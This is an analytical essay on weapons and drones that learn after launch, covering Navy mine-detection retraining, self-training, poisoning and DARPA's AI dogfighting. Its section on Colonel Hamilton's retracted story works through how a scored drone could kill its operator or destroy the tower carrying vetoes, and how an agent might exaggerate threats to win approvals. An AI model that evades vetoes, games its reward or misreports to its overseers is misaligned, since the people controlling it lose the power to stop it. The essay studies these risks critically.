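Those involved all promote how quickly the models can be updated. Ksiazek said that deploying an updated model used to take six months and now takes less than a week. ExecutiveBiz, summarising DIU's announcement of June 2024, reports a 97 per cent cut in update time during an exercise in the autumn of 2023. These figures are consistent, since going from six months to six days is a cut of about 97 per cent. Domino also claims that the time needed to retrain a model for a wider range of threats fell from twelve months to six days.

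These figures come from the office that ran the project and from companies that sell the software, and the 97 per cent comes from one exercise. The improvement is also measured against a worst case, since Navy Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) gives the old update time as "up to six months". In the same article, Domino's chief operating officer says that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". This was a sales pitch about a hypothetical move, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

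None of these accounts gives the share of mines the drones found before and after an update, or the number of false alarms. On the minehunting itself, Bloomberg reports only that the search took half as long and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and ended two days earlier. A new recogniser could reach the drones in six days and still be worse than the old one, and a shorter update cycle leaves less time to test for that.

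The Navy has been satisfied enough to keep paying for the work. The first contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI Amid DoD’s Renewed Urgency* (2025) announced a further $16.5 million, and in April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino up to $99.7 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) notes that the work is also moving beyond mines, and DIU told Bloomberg that it would explore using the technology to identify enemy ships and planes. Mistaking a fish trap for a mine wastes some time, but a system with the same error rate that attacked what it found would attack things it had misidentified.

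### Noticing that conditions have changed

If the Navy removed people from this cycle one at a time, it could start with the developers who watch for distribution shift, because software already does much of their work. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes a tool that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers. The tool compares new images with those from training and alerts the developers when the two sets diverge. Nobody has to label the images for this, so in principle a drone could make the comparison by itself.

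But the comparison only detects that the images look different, which may not matter. Mud may darken every picture and leave the mines as easy to recognise as before. Colijn and Podar point out that the right answer for a given input can change too, for instance when legal definitions change. This is worse, because a tool that looks for unfamiliar images will miss it. If an army abandons its trucks and farmers start driving them, the trucks look exactly as they did in training. A person who had heard about the farmers would know that the recogniser was out of date.

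### Knowing whether an identification was right

Fiddler's case study includes a good example of what labels are for. The model's raw scores for one image were 2.07 for "ship", 0.93 for "plane" and −1.45 for "seafloor". It classified the image as a ship because that score was the highest, but the image was labeled "plane".

The usual way to turn such scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities is

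$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

which here gives 74 per cent for ship, 24 for plane and 2 for seafloor. Nothing in these numbers reveals the mistake, and plenty of correct identifications would produce similar ones. The developers can see the error only because the right answer came from somewhere other than the model.

Labels are hard to get even in peacetime. Bryan, Haines and Hunter note in *Automatic recognition of underwater munitions from multi-view sonar surveys* that underwater vehicles can collect large amounts of sonar data, but labelling it takes a long time. Mine hunters at least have an object that stays in place, so they can take a day to send the drone past again from another angle or send a different vehicle with a camera.

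An attack usually removes this possibility because it destroys the evidence. A burning tractor and a burning tank may look much alike from above, especially through smoke. A one-way drone is also destroyed in the attack, so it can't inspect the result. A second drone could stay behind and film, but its pictures would have to reach the model that learns from them, and jamming may have cut the link. The risk of jamming was one reason for wanting the weapon to learn by itself.

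The US Navy is working on ways to confirm the result of a strike. DIU's mine-clearing challenge lists optical or acoustic confirmation by an underwater, surface or aerial vehicle as an objective. NAVSEA, the Navy's Sea Systems Command, has a project called MEASUR to automate damage assessment, including whether a threat has been neutralised. This is useful to a commander, but it doesn't establish whether the target was a mine. If the "mine" was a fish trap, an accurate damage assessment would confirm that the fish trap had been destroyed, and a model that treated destruction as success would learn to attack more fish traps.

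Wrongful harm is the hardest outcome for a weapon to sense. Nothing aboard the drone in Zaporizhzhia could have recorded the three deaths there as an error. Establishing who was hit often takes witnesses, hospital records or an investigation, and these arrive days or months later, if at all. The feedback is also one-sided, because a weapon could at best learn about the objects it attacked and would never receive a correction about the targets it passed over.

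Designers could replace the missing answer with something the weapon can measure. Colijn and Podar imagine a system that is meant to reduce the enemy's presence and measures its success by how much gunfire it detects. It begins attacking construction sites and fireworks, because silencing them also reduces the noise. Any substitute signal is safe only as long as it rises and falls with what the designers care about, and to check that, someone needs to know the right answers.

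### How a model's own errors become its lessons

A model can still learn without outside answers through self-training, in which it labels new examples itself and then trains on those labels as though a person had supplied them. In the earlier example, drones observed 10,000 objects, of which 100 were targets, and the recogniser flagged 293. If all 293 become new examples of "target", 198 of those labels, or 68 per cent, are wrong.

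A developer could easily miss this. If the 9,707 unflagged objects become examples of "not a target", only five of those labels are wrong, and the complete set of 10,000 labels is 98 per cent correct. Nearly all the errors are among the 293 flagged objects, which are the examples the model learns from when it learns what to attack.

Training on a wrong label can also spread the mistake to similar objects. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a farm trailer scores 0.83. The training program treats the trailer as a certain target and adjusts the parameters until it scores close to 1. Similar trailers that used to score 0.75 now score higher too, some of them above the threshold. On the next flight the recogniser flags these as well, and they become new training examples.

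How fast this happens depends on the model and the data. As a purely hypothetical example, if each round doubled the false-alarm rate and left the detection rate unchanged, the second round would produce 396 false alarms alongside the 95 targets, so 81 per cent of the new target examples would be wrong. In the third round, 89 per cent would be wrong, and the model's scores could be rising throughout.

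Two obvious remedies are a stricter threshold and outside confirmation. The stricter threshold from the earlier example detects 80 per cent of targets and flags 0.5 per cent of everything else. For outside confirmation, a hypothetical second sensor checks the flagged objects and confirms 90 per cent of the real targets among them. It might wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the flagged non-targets, or half of them if it is prone to the same errors as the first sensor.

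| What becomes a new "target" example | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything flagged | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Only objects above the stricter threshold | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| Flagged objects that an independent sensor confirms | 86 | 10 | 10% |
| Flagged objects that a similarly fooled sensor confirms | 86 | 99 | 54% |

The stricter threshold helps, but it selects the examples that the model already recognises best. It excludes a snow-covered tank with a score of 0.6, which is the kind of example the update was meant to teach. The threshold also becomes less strict over time, because self-training raises the scores while the threshold stays fixed. Outside confirmation works much better, as long as the second source makes different mistakes. A second camera adds little if both are looking at the same decoy, because it can fool both.

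A sailor who reviews all 293 objects improves the data in a way that neither remedy does. The 198 false alarms, which would have ruined the self-trained model, become correctly labelled examples of things that look like targets but aren't. Such examples are about the most useful a developer can get, and they make the supervised model better.

Self-training can work. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each mathematics problem many times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the model for giving it. Without being given any correct answers, the model more than doubled its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. The method works when the majority is right more often than a single attempt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method and at first did about as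 well as training with the correct answers. With longer training, performance collapsed because the model could earn the reward by giving consistent answers, whether or not they were right.

The results come from language models solving mathematics problems, so they provide little information about how quickly a sonar or camera model would go wrong. They do show that early improvement is weak evidence of later safety. The base rates also differ, because a recogniser whose alarms are wrong two times out of three starts with a majority that misleads.

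### Adjusting the model during use

Test-time adaptation is a milder technique in which a model adjusts itself slightly as new, unlabelled inputs arrive. The simplest version only recalculates a few averages. If fog makes every image paler, the model measures the new average brightness and contrast and rescales its internal signals to match. This doesn't require identifying any objects, so there are no wrong labels to learn from. This version is probably the most defensible form of learning after activation.

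Many methods go further and adjust parameters to make the model's predictions more decisive. They reduce the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely and zero when one answer has all the probability. In the sonar example, where "ship" had 74 per cent, the quickest way to reduce entropy is to push "ship" towards 100. If the image shows a plane, the adjustment raises the probability of a wrong answer. The method depends on confident predictions usually being right, which they often are on standard image tests but might not be where targets are rare.

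Small errors can also add up over a long deployment. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on a long stream of images in which the type of corruption kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that hadn't adapted. The paper's simple alternative, which adapts but regularly resets the model to its original state, matched or beat the others. Resetting is a sensible precaution for a weapon too, but it limits how much the weapon can learn.

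More recent work hasn't removed the doubts. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets, using models that link images with text. The newer methods gained little over an early one, and higher accuracy often came with less trustworthy behaviour in other ways, such as confidence that no longer matched how often the model was right. That could cancel the benefit for a weapon that attacks when its confidence score passes a threshold.

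### Keeping old skills

A model retrained to detect mines on a rocky seabed may get worse at detecting them on sand, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters contribute to many skills. Adjusting them to reduce errors on rock can increase errors on sand if the training data doesn't also include sand. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and found that it lost this ability while learning to add two.

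AMMO's developers can deal with this fairly easily by keeping the old images, mixing them with the new ones and testing the retrained model on both. A drone could carry a sample of old images for this purpose too. Other methods limit how much the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks can change. Each method gives up some new learning to preserve the old, and someone has to decide which old skills the model must keep. For a weapon, those should include recognising ambulances, even if none has appeared for weeks.

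Forgetting remains a problem in much larger models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a language model write its own training material about short passages of text. After training on this material, it correctly answered 47.0 per cent of questions about the passages without seeing them again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. But its performance on earlier passages declined as it trained on new ones. It had also learned to write good training material by being scored on questions with known answers, so it still relied on an outside signal.

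In 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme for systems that would keep learning in use without forgetting old skills, and apply those skills to new situations. Some teams looked for ideas in biology, since animals learn throughout their lives without losing everything they knew. Others built learning systems and tested them in simulated driving, drone flight and computer games.

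The programme also worked out how to measure forgetting. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) compares how well a system does a task just after learning it with how well it does the same task after learning others. It separately measures whether learning one task helps with another. This was an advance, because the claim that a system "keeps learning" had been vague. But a simulator registers whether the car has crashed or the game is lost, and gives the learner a score every time. The programme's results are therefore mostly about forgetting, and don't show where a weapon would get its score.

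### Checking the new model before using it

The next human task to automate is testing the retrained model. A drone could do part of this itself by carrying a set of labelled images, running the updated model on them before using it, and going back to the old version if the results were worse. This would catch much of the forgetting that retraining can cause.

A test on stored images would not show whether the model had learned the right thing about the new conditions, because those images come from the old ones. If snow has fallen since launch, the drone has no labelled pictures of this landscape in snow. The model could pass the test by recognising tanks in summer images, even if it has begun to classify snow-covered tractors as tanks.

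Testing would also require many images. For 90 per cent of its alarms to be right, the recogniser in the earlier example, which detected 95 targets, could flag no more than about one in 940 non-targets. To have 95 per cent confidence that a new model met this standard, a tester would need to run it on roughly 2,800 labelled non-targets from the new conditions and get no false alarms. With fewer images, a model that fell short could more easily pass by luck. People would have to collect and label the images, and the model would need testing again after the next update.

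Engineers could avoid some of this by letting the weapon change only a few parameters, and only within a range they had tested before launch. That would partly answer Lundgren and Wood's objection that nobody could adequately test a weapon that learns in use. However, a wider range gives testers more possible models to cover, and a range narrow enough to test may be too narrow for the weapon to adapt to the change that made learning necessary.

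### When an enemy chooses the examples

An enemy can fool a frozen model with a decoy. If the model learns from the encounter, the decoy can also affect the model's behavior after it is gone. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately corrupting training data. In a war, the enemy controls much of what the sensors record, so there is usually more reason to suspect tampering in field data than in data from a company's warehouse.

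Corrupting a learning system may take only a few bad examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden fault in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had far more clean training data, but this did not protect it. The fault was harmless, making the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and the number can't be assumed to apply to a target recogniser. The result does show that a few bad examples don't always disappear among many good ones.

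The defences conflict with the purpose of learning. A weapon could reject any example that looked too unlike its training data, but it would then also reject the new camouflage it needs to learn. The images alone don't show whether a change is natural or staged. AMMO's sailors and developers can be deceived as well, but they can compare a strange find with other intelligence, ask why it turned up where it did, and leave it out of the training set until they know more.

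### The case for letting a weapon learn

The best argument for learning after activation is that a frozen model also makes mistakes. When snow raised the false-alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent in the earlier example, the recogniser flagged 297 more wrong objects among the 10,000. An adjustment that brought the rate back to 2 per cent would prevent those extra false alarms. Snow can fall in an afternoon, so even AMMO's six days would be too slow. A commander who can't recall a weapon or send it a new model might reasonably prefer a weapon that can correct for the weather on its own.

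The argument is strongest for machines that return and can look again. A surveillance drone could photograph an object from several angles over several days and keep only the labels that held up. The Navy has looked for something more adaptive than a frozen model. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call to companies, asks for "adaptive" recognition software for underwater vehicles. A drone can also run the recogniser onboard while a person still reviews the results. Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026) carries a company's announcement of seabed drones that work this way.

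The most plausible design for a one-way weapon would let it learn only to hold back. If the images no longer resembled its training data, it could raise its threshold for attacking or break off the attack, but it could never attack anything its original model would have left alone. Learning this way would not require confirmation that a target was real, and a mistake in learning would usually mean a missed target. An enemy could exploit this design by making the surroundings look strange, so armed forces would have to accept that some of these weapons would come down without attacking anything.

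## The reported drone that attacked its operator, and the AI pilot that was really flown

A learning weapon can go wrong even without an enemy misleading it, if its designers train it to maximise a score that leaves out something they care about. The best-known illustration is a story about a simulated drone that killed its operator to earn more points. US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told it in 2023 as though the simulation had taken place, then said that it hadn't. He was also working on fighter jets flown by software, and those flights are much better evidence of what this kind of training produces.

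### What Colonel Hamilton said

Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations when he spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* summarised his talk as a warning that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach a goal. In his example, a simulated drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but the operator sometimes vetoed an attack, so the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower that carried the vetoes.

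Hamilton said, "We were training it in simulation," which sounded like a first-hand report. The story spread quickly on social media, and outlets including Vice reported it as an Air Force test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the society added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the drone came from a thought experiment devised outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

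Some doubt remained about the denial. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure simulation at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. Full Fact couldn't check which simulations the Air Force had run, or find out who had devised the thought experiment. But Hamilton was in charge of this kind of testing and withdrew the story himself, so the story is not evidence of how any drone has behaved. He still called the scenario "a plausible outcome", and that claim can be examined wherever the story came from.

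### How a score can reward the wrong behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a score instead of from labelled examples. The program, which researchers call an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that can be negative. It repeats this until the run ends. Its total score is

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. At first, the agent acts more or less at random. After each run, the training program makes the actions that led to a better score more likely and the others less likely. After a great many runs, the agent has a policy, a rule for which action to take in which situation.

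Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, with γ set to 1, and the operator vetoes attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys destroys seven sites and earns 70 points. One that stops the vetoes from reaching it can destroy all ten and earn 100. Training favours the higher score, and therefore evading the veto, even if the drone doesn't resent the operator or have any concept of what an operator is.

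Now the trainers deduct 50 points for harming the operator. Killing the operator and destroying all ten sites earns only 50 points, so the drone scores higher by obeying. But destroying the tower and all ten sites still earns 100, because the tower carries no penalty. The trainers could add one, but the drone might then do equally well through a loophole they hadn't thought of, such as flying out of radio range or attacking before the operator has had time to answer.

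The penalty for killing the operator also has to exceed the points the drone loses to vetoes, which is 10 for each vetoed site. A penalty of 50 is enough for three vetoes, but on a mission with six, the drone would score 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator.

The War Zone asked why the trainers in the story had made the drone "lose points" for attacking its own side instead of blocking such attacks altogether. Separate software that training can't change could prevent the drone from attacking anything without an explicit yes from the operator.

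| What the drone tries to do | No penalty | 50 points off for harming the operator | No attack without a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kill the operator, then attack every site | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroy the tower, then attack every site | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the block in place, the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator, because silence no longer counts as permission. Hamilton's story therefore makes sense only if the drone could attack without hearing from the operator, which is odd for a system in which a human gives the final yes or no. Even with the block, if the operator relies on the drone's reports, the drone could get more approvals, and so more points, by exaggerating threats.

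Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, described a similar safeguard in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. He said aircraft designers always include a second computer, programmed by older methods, that can shut off the first when it does something strange. This works if engineers can specify "strange" in advance, which is fairly easy for an attack on the drone's own base but harder for an attack on the wrong truck.

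### What else would have to be true

Hamilton's drone would require both a badly chosen score and a simulator that made the harmful action possible. In a simple simulator, a veto might be just a signal that arrives at a certain moment, whatever the drone does. Somebody would have to put the operator and the tower into the simulation, let the drone aim at them, and program the vetoes to stop when either was destroyed.

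The agent would then have to learn that hitting the tower raises its score. If it learned by plain trial and error, it would have to hit the tower by chance, probably many times, and score higher afterwards. An agent that plans with an internal model of the world could work this out without trying it, but only if the model included how the vetoes reach the agent.

This learning either happens before the mission or continues during it. If it happens before, the drone can fly with a frozen model and still attack the tower, but testers have a chance to discover the problem in simulation. If it happens during the mission, the drone has to learn in the field that destroying its own tower raises its score. The War Zone wondered whether the drone had been able to rewrite its own parameters during flight, but the story can be explained without that. As Hamilton told it, everything happened in training,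 and people changed the scoring between rounds.

The story also complicates the fourth kind of adaptation, a change in the target profile or the goal. The drone's goal is always to collect points for missile sites, but its targets change because attacking other things helps it collect those points. Fixing a weapon's goal before launch therefore doesn't fix its targets, unless something else limits what it can attack.

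Experts were sceptical of the story. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, didn't think it could have happened as described, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, said learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller. More often, they take instructions literally or find a flaw in the scoring. His favourite example is a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

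Shanahan also said that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught such a fault. That is plausible for a drone that attacks its operator in simulation, which is hard to overlook. But the review could miss a fault that appears only on missions with six vetoes if the testers never ran one. In 2026, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that AI agents had acted outside their assigned scope in tests. These reports support Hamilton's general warning but don't show that a drone has ever attacked its operator.

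### An AI pilot that learned in simulation

The aircraft Hamilton's colleagues were testing came out of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA began in 2019 to find out whether pilots could trust software in air combat. DARPA chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as the test problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that human pilots also have to master these basic manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions.

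In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, agents flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. One of the agents had learned several policies beforehand, each specialised for a different part of a fight, along with a further policy that chose among them during the fight.

ACE's agents later trained in what programme manager Ryan Hefron called "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Developers rewarded the agents for doing the right thing instead of giving them reports of fights between human pilots to copy, and the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. Those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team had to add one before the real dogfights. This is a mild, documented counterpart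 to Hamilton's story, because a score that counted only winning would have given an agent no reason to avoid a turn that could break the aircraft.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

In December 2022, developers loaded their AI agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied their own agents. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary.

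Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, which he said was to be expected. A simulator uses a model of an aircraft's aerodynamics to calculate how it moves, and no model is exact. If the simulated jet turns slightly more tightly than the real one, an agent will have learned to rely on turns that the real jet can't make. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it searches for whatever behavior scores well, and exploiting a fault in the simulator may score very well. The mismatch between the simulator and the real jet is a form of distribution shift, which affects how the aircraft flies as well as what its sensors detect.

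People dealt with these differences by changing the software. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Some changes took only a day, Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports. That is even faster than the Navy's updates to its mine detector. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said the team moved to real dogfights only after simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe. He also said there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

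### The dogfights and the safety pilots

In September 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agent began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then met the other jet nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests between AI and a human pilot in real aircraft. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

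Officials have not revealed who won. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said of DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft that "the AI wins routinely" in the way the test was structured, but did not say whether he meant real flights or simulations. Without the number of fights and their starting conditions, the remark is weak evidence of how good the agent was in the air.

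Kendall was clearer about supervision. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and software needs far less. He said people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene. If he is right, watching a dogfight doesn't amount to human supervision. The safety pilots are only a partial counterexample. They could disengage the agent to prevent a crash, but losing the fight as a result doesn't matter in a test.

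### What has flown since

In May 2024, Kendall flew in an AI-controlled F-16 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The tests were still far from combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a new simulator for AI pilots, notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

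In April 2026, an infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38, a crewed jet, and passed the tracking data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) presents this as a step from simulated target data to live data. The company built both the agent and the pod, and its announcement doesn't include the number of attempts.

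In parallel tests that month, the Air Force tried out improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users have set, according to U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Like Wright's second computer, such rules are meant to stop the agent from making a forbidden manoeuvre, even if it would score well.

The Air Force has also begun to use ordinary F-16s. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying one at Eglin as part of VENOM, a project to convert standard fighters into test aircraft for AI. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. Hamilton had worked on VENOM by the time he gave his talk.

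### Whether the agent learned in flight or chose targets

Everything officials have described suggests that the agent learned on the ground. It trained in simulation and changed when people changed its software. Technicians loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off, and the pilots could switch between agents during a flight. Either could change how the jet flew without any learning in the air. "The AI taught itself to dogfight" fairly describes the training, but it doesn't mean the AI was still learning during flights.

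The agents didn't choose whom to fight either. In 2023, the test team designated the opposing F-16 before the fight began. In 2026, the infrared pod supplied the track of the T-38, and the agent worked out how to reach it. This is the second kind of adaptation, re-planning a route to a target someone else set, although the agent does it very quickly against an opponent that is also manoeuvring. Nobody has reported a test in which an agent had to distinguish an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

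DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will test several agents at once in fights beyond visual range, where they will have incomplete information and face changing conditions. Such fights require deciding which distant aircraft are hostile and which to attack first. DARPA expects human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, but doesn't specify in its announcement whether a pilot would approve each target.

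## British and American documents that predicted self-aware military systems

In 2011, the British Ministry of Defence used the word "self-aware" in a note about drones, as part of a definition that no existing drone could meet. In 2015, a Pentagon research official included "system self-awareness" on a slide. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed cited that slide the following year as evidence that the Pentagon was building a self-aware robot army, but the slide only listed the phrase among research trends and did not define it.

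### Three kinds of awareness

Situational awareness is knowledge of what is happening outside the system, such as where a drone is, which vehicles are near it and where they are probably heading. Functional self-awareness is usable information about the system's own state, limits and likely errors. A drone with some functional self-awareness might detect that ice has covered its lens, or that the landscape looks unlike anything in its training data, and rely less on its image recognition. Conscious experience means there is something it feels like to be the system.

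A machine can have a lot of one kind of awareness and very little of another. One drone might track forty vehicles accurately but have no information about how often it mistakes tractors for tanks. Another might correctly detect that its camera has failed but have almost no other information. Either drone could work this way without feeling anything.

Functional self-awareness matters most for whether a weapon can adapt safely. A weapon that could estimate its own reliability could use that estimate to hold fire when snow or netting made its recogniser less accurate. Researchers can measure this ability by comparing a system's confidence with its results. Consciousness wouldn't guarantee it, since people are conscious and still often overconfident.

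### A British definition that no drone could meet

The British wording comes from the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), or JDN 2/11. The document was meant to prompt debate about how Britain might use drones up to 2030, and its preface says it does not describe a consensus.

The documents distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows a set of rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. They defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher level intent and direction" and works out for itself how to bring about the result its commander wants. People may still oversee it, but it doesn't depend on them. Its mission as a whole should be predictable, though its individual actions may not be.

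The authors added that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and would respond to events at least as well as a crewed aircraft. This would take a human level of situational understanding, which was "not yet achievable", so no drone in service or in development was autonomous. Manufacturers might call their products autonomous, but a drone that followed rules, however complex, was only automated.

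The phrase is part of an explanation of what a machine would have to be like to be called autonomous, so "will" is closer in meaning to "must". Out of context, it sounds like a forecast that self-aware drones were coming.

The passage most directly supports situational awareness, since it explains self-awareness through situational understanding. It also implies some functional self-awareness, because a machine that responded as well as a pilot would have to take account of its own fuel, damage and doubt, as a pilot does. The phrase "in effect" suggests that the passage is about behaviour, and nothing in it concerns whether the machine would feel anything.

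Under the definition, a weapon could change what it attacks, with nobody checking, and still not count as autonomous. Suppose a drone updates its own recogniser during flight and begins to attack tractors as well as tanks. It isn't autonomous, because it doesn't understand its commander's intent. It doesn't fit the description of an automated system well either, because someone who knew its rules at launch could no longer predict what it would attack. Under the guidance for complex systems, it would probably still count as automated, since a learning procedure is itself a set of instructions.

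The definition of "unmanned aircraft" excluded one-way drones, meaning anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to come back. Under these definitions, a Harpy, which picks its own radar to attack, would have been neither autonomous nor an unmanned aircraft.

### How the definition became policy

The campaign group Drone Wars reports in *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin* that the Ministry took the note off its website for six months because of press coverage in 2011. The coverage followed the note's frank discussion of the ethics and law of drones in general.

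The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), or JDP 0-30.2, replaced it. The chapter on terminology no longer uses "self-aware", but it keeps the definition, including the understanding of intent. The Ministry also tied its terms to British policy on autonomous weapons and to its reading of international law. It declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", and that such systems did not exist and probably wouldn't for many years, if ever.

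Because the definition was so demanding, the promise restricted Britain very little. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a researcher's submission to a parliamentary inquiry in 2023, gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but the Ministry classed it as automated.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI asked the government to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with "that used by the rest of the world", and ministers refused. The campaign group Article 36 argued in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that the definition let Britain appear progressive while leaving it free to build increasingly autonomous weapons. The group also argued that the definition had kept Britain from contributing much to the talks in Geneva, where other states were discussing weapons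 that might soon exist.

The criticism is right about the definition, which set no limit on how much of the targeting a machine could do, but the Ministry of Defence faced other constraints. It wrote that British drones went through legal reviews before entering service and flew under the same rules of engagement as crewed aircraft. Those requirements apply whether or not anyone calls a drone autonomous.

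The Ministry loosened its position slightly in another 2018 paper, *Human-Machine Teaming*. According to Article 36, an annex to the paper acknowledged that engineers may call even a simple mechanical device autonomous, whereas lawyers and ethicists use the word for something with agency. For practical purposes, the annex recommended treating autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to a particular task. Article 36 welcomed this as a "subtle" shift, though the Ministry had kept its old definition. Judging autonomy by task works better for adaptive weapons, because one can then ask how much of the recognising, choosing and learning a weapon does without a person.

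The Ministry of Defence had withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017) by the time Watts wrote in April 2023. The withdrawal may have been routine, since the government's web page for the document names *UK Air Power* as its replacement and doesn't mention the criticism. *UK Air Power* repeated the promise more narrowly, stating that Britain has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and doesn't intend to develop them.

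Watts asked the Ministry to clarify that promise because Britain had ordered the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition. Its operators approve each strike, but officials at its manufacturer have said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Whether an upgraded Switchblade would break the promise depends on what "autonomous" means. A 2022 policy statement avoids part of this difficulty because its test is whether people are meaningfully involved, which doesn't depend on what the machine understands.

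### "System self-awareness" on a Pentagon slide

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the Pentagon's autonomy research to an industry conference. Bornstein led a group that coordinated this research across the armed services, with $149 million budgeted for that year. His slides describe autonomy as a capability that lets a system perform a particular action automatically or govern itself "within specified boundaries". One slide reads "Neither Warfighter nor machine is truly autonomous". Unlike the British authors, Bornstein didn't make self-awareness a condition of autonomy.

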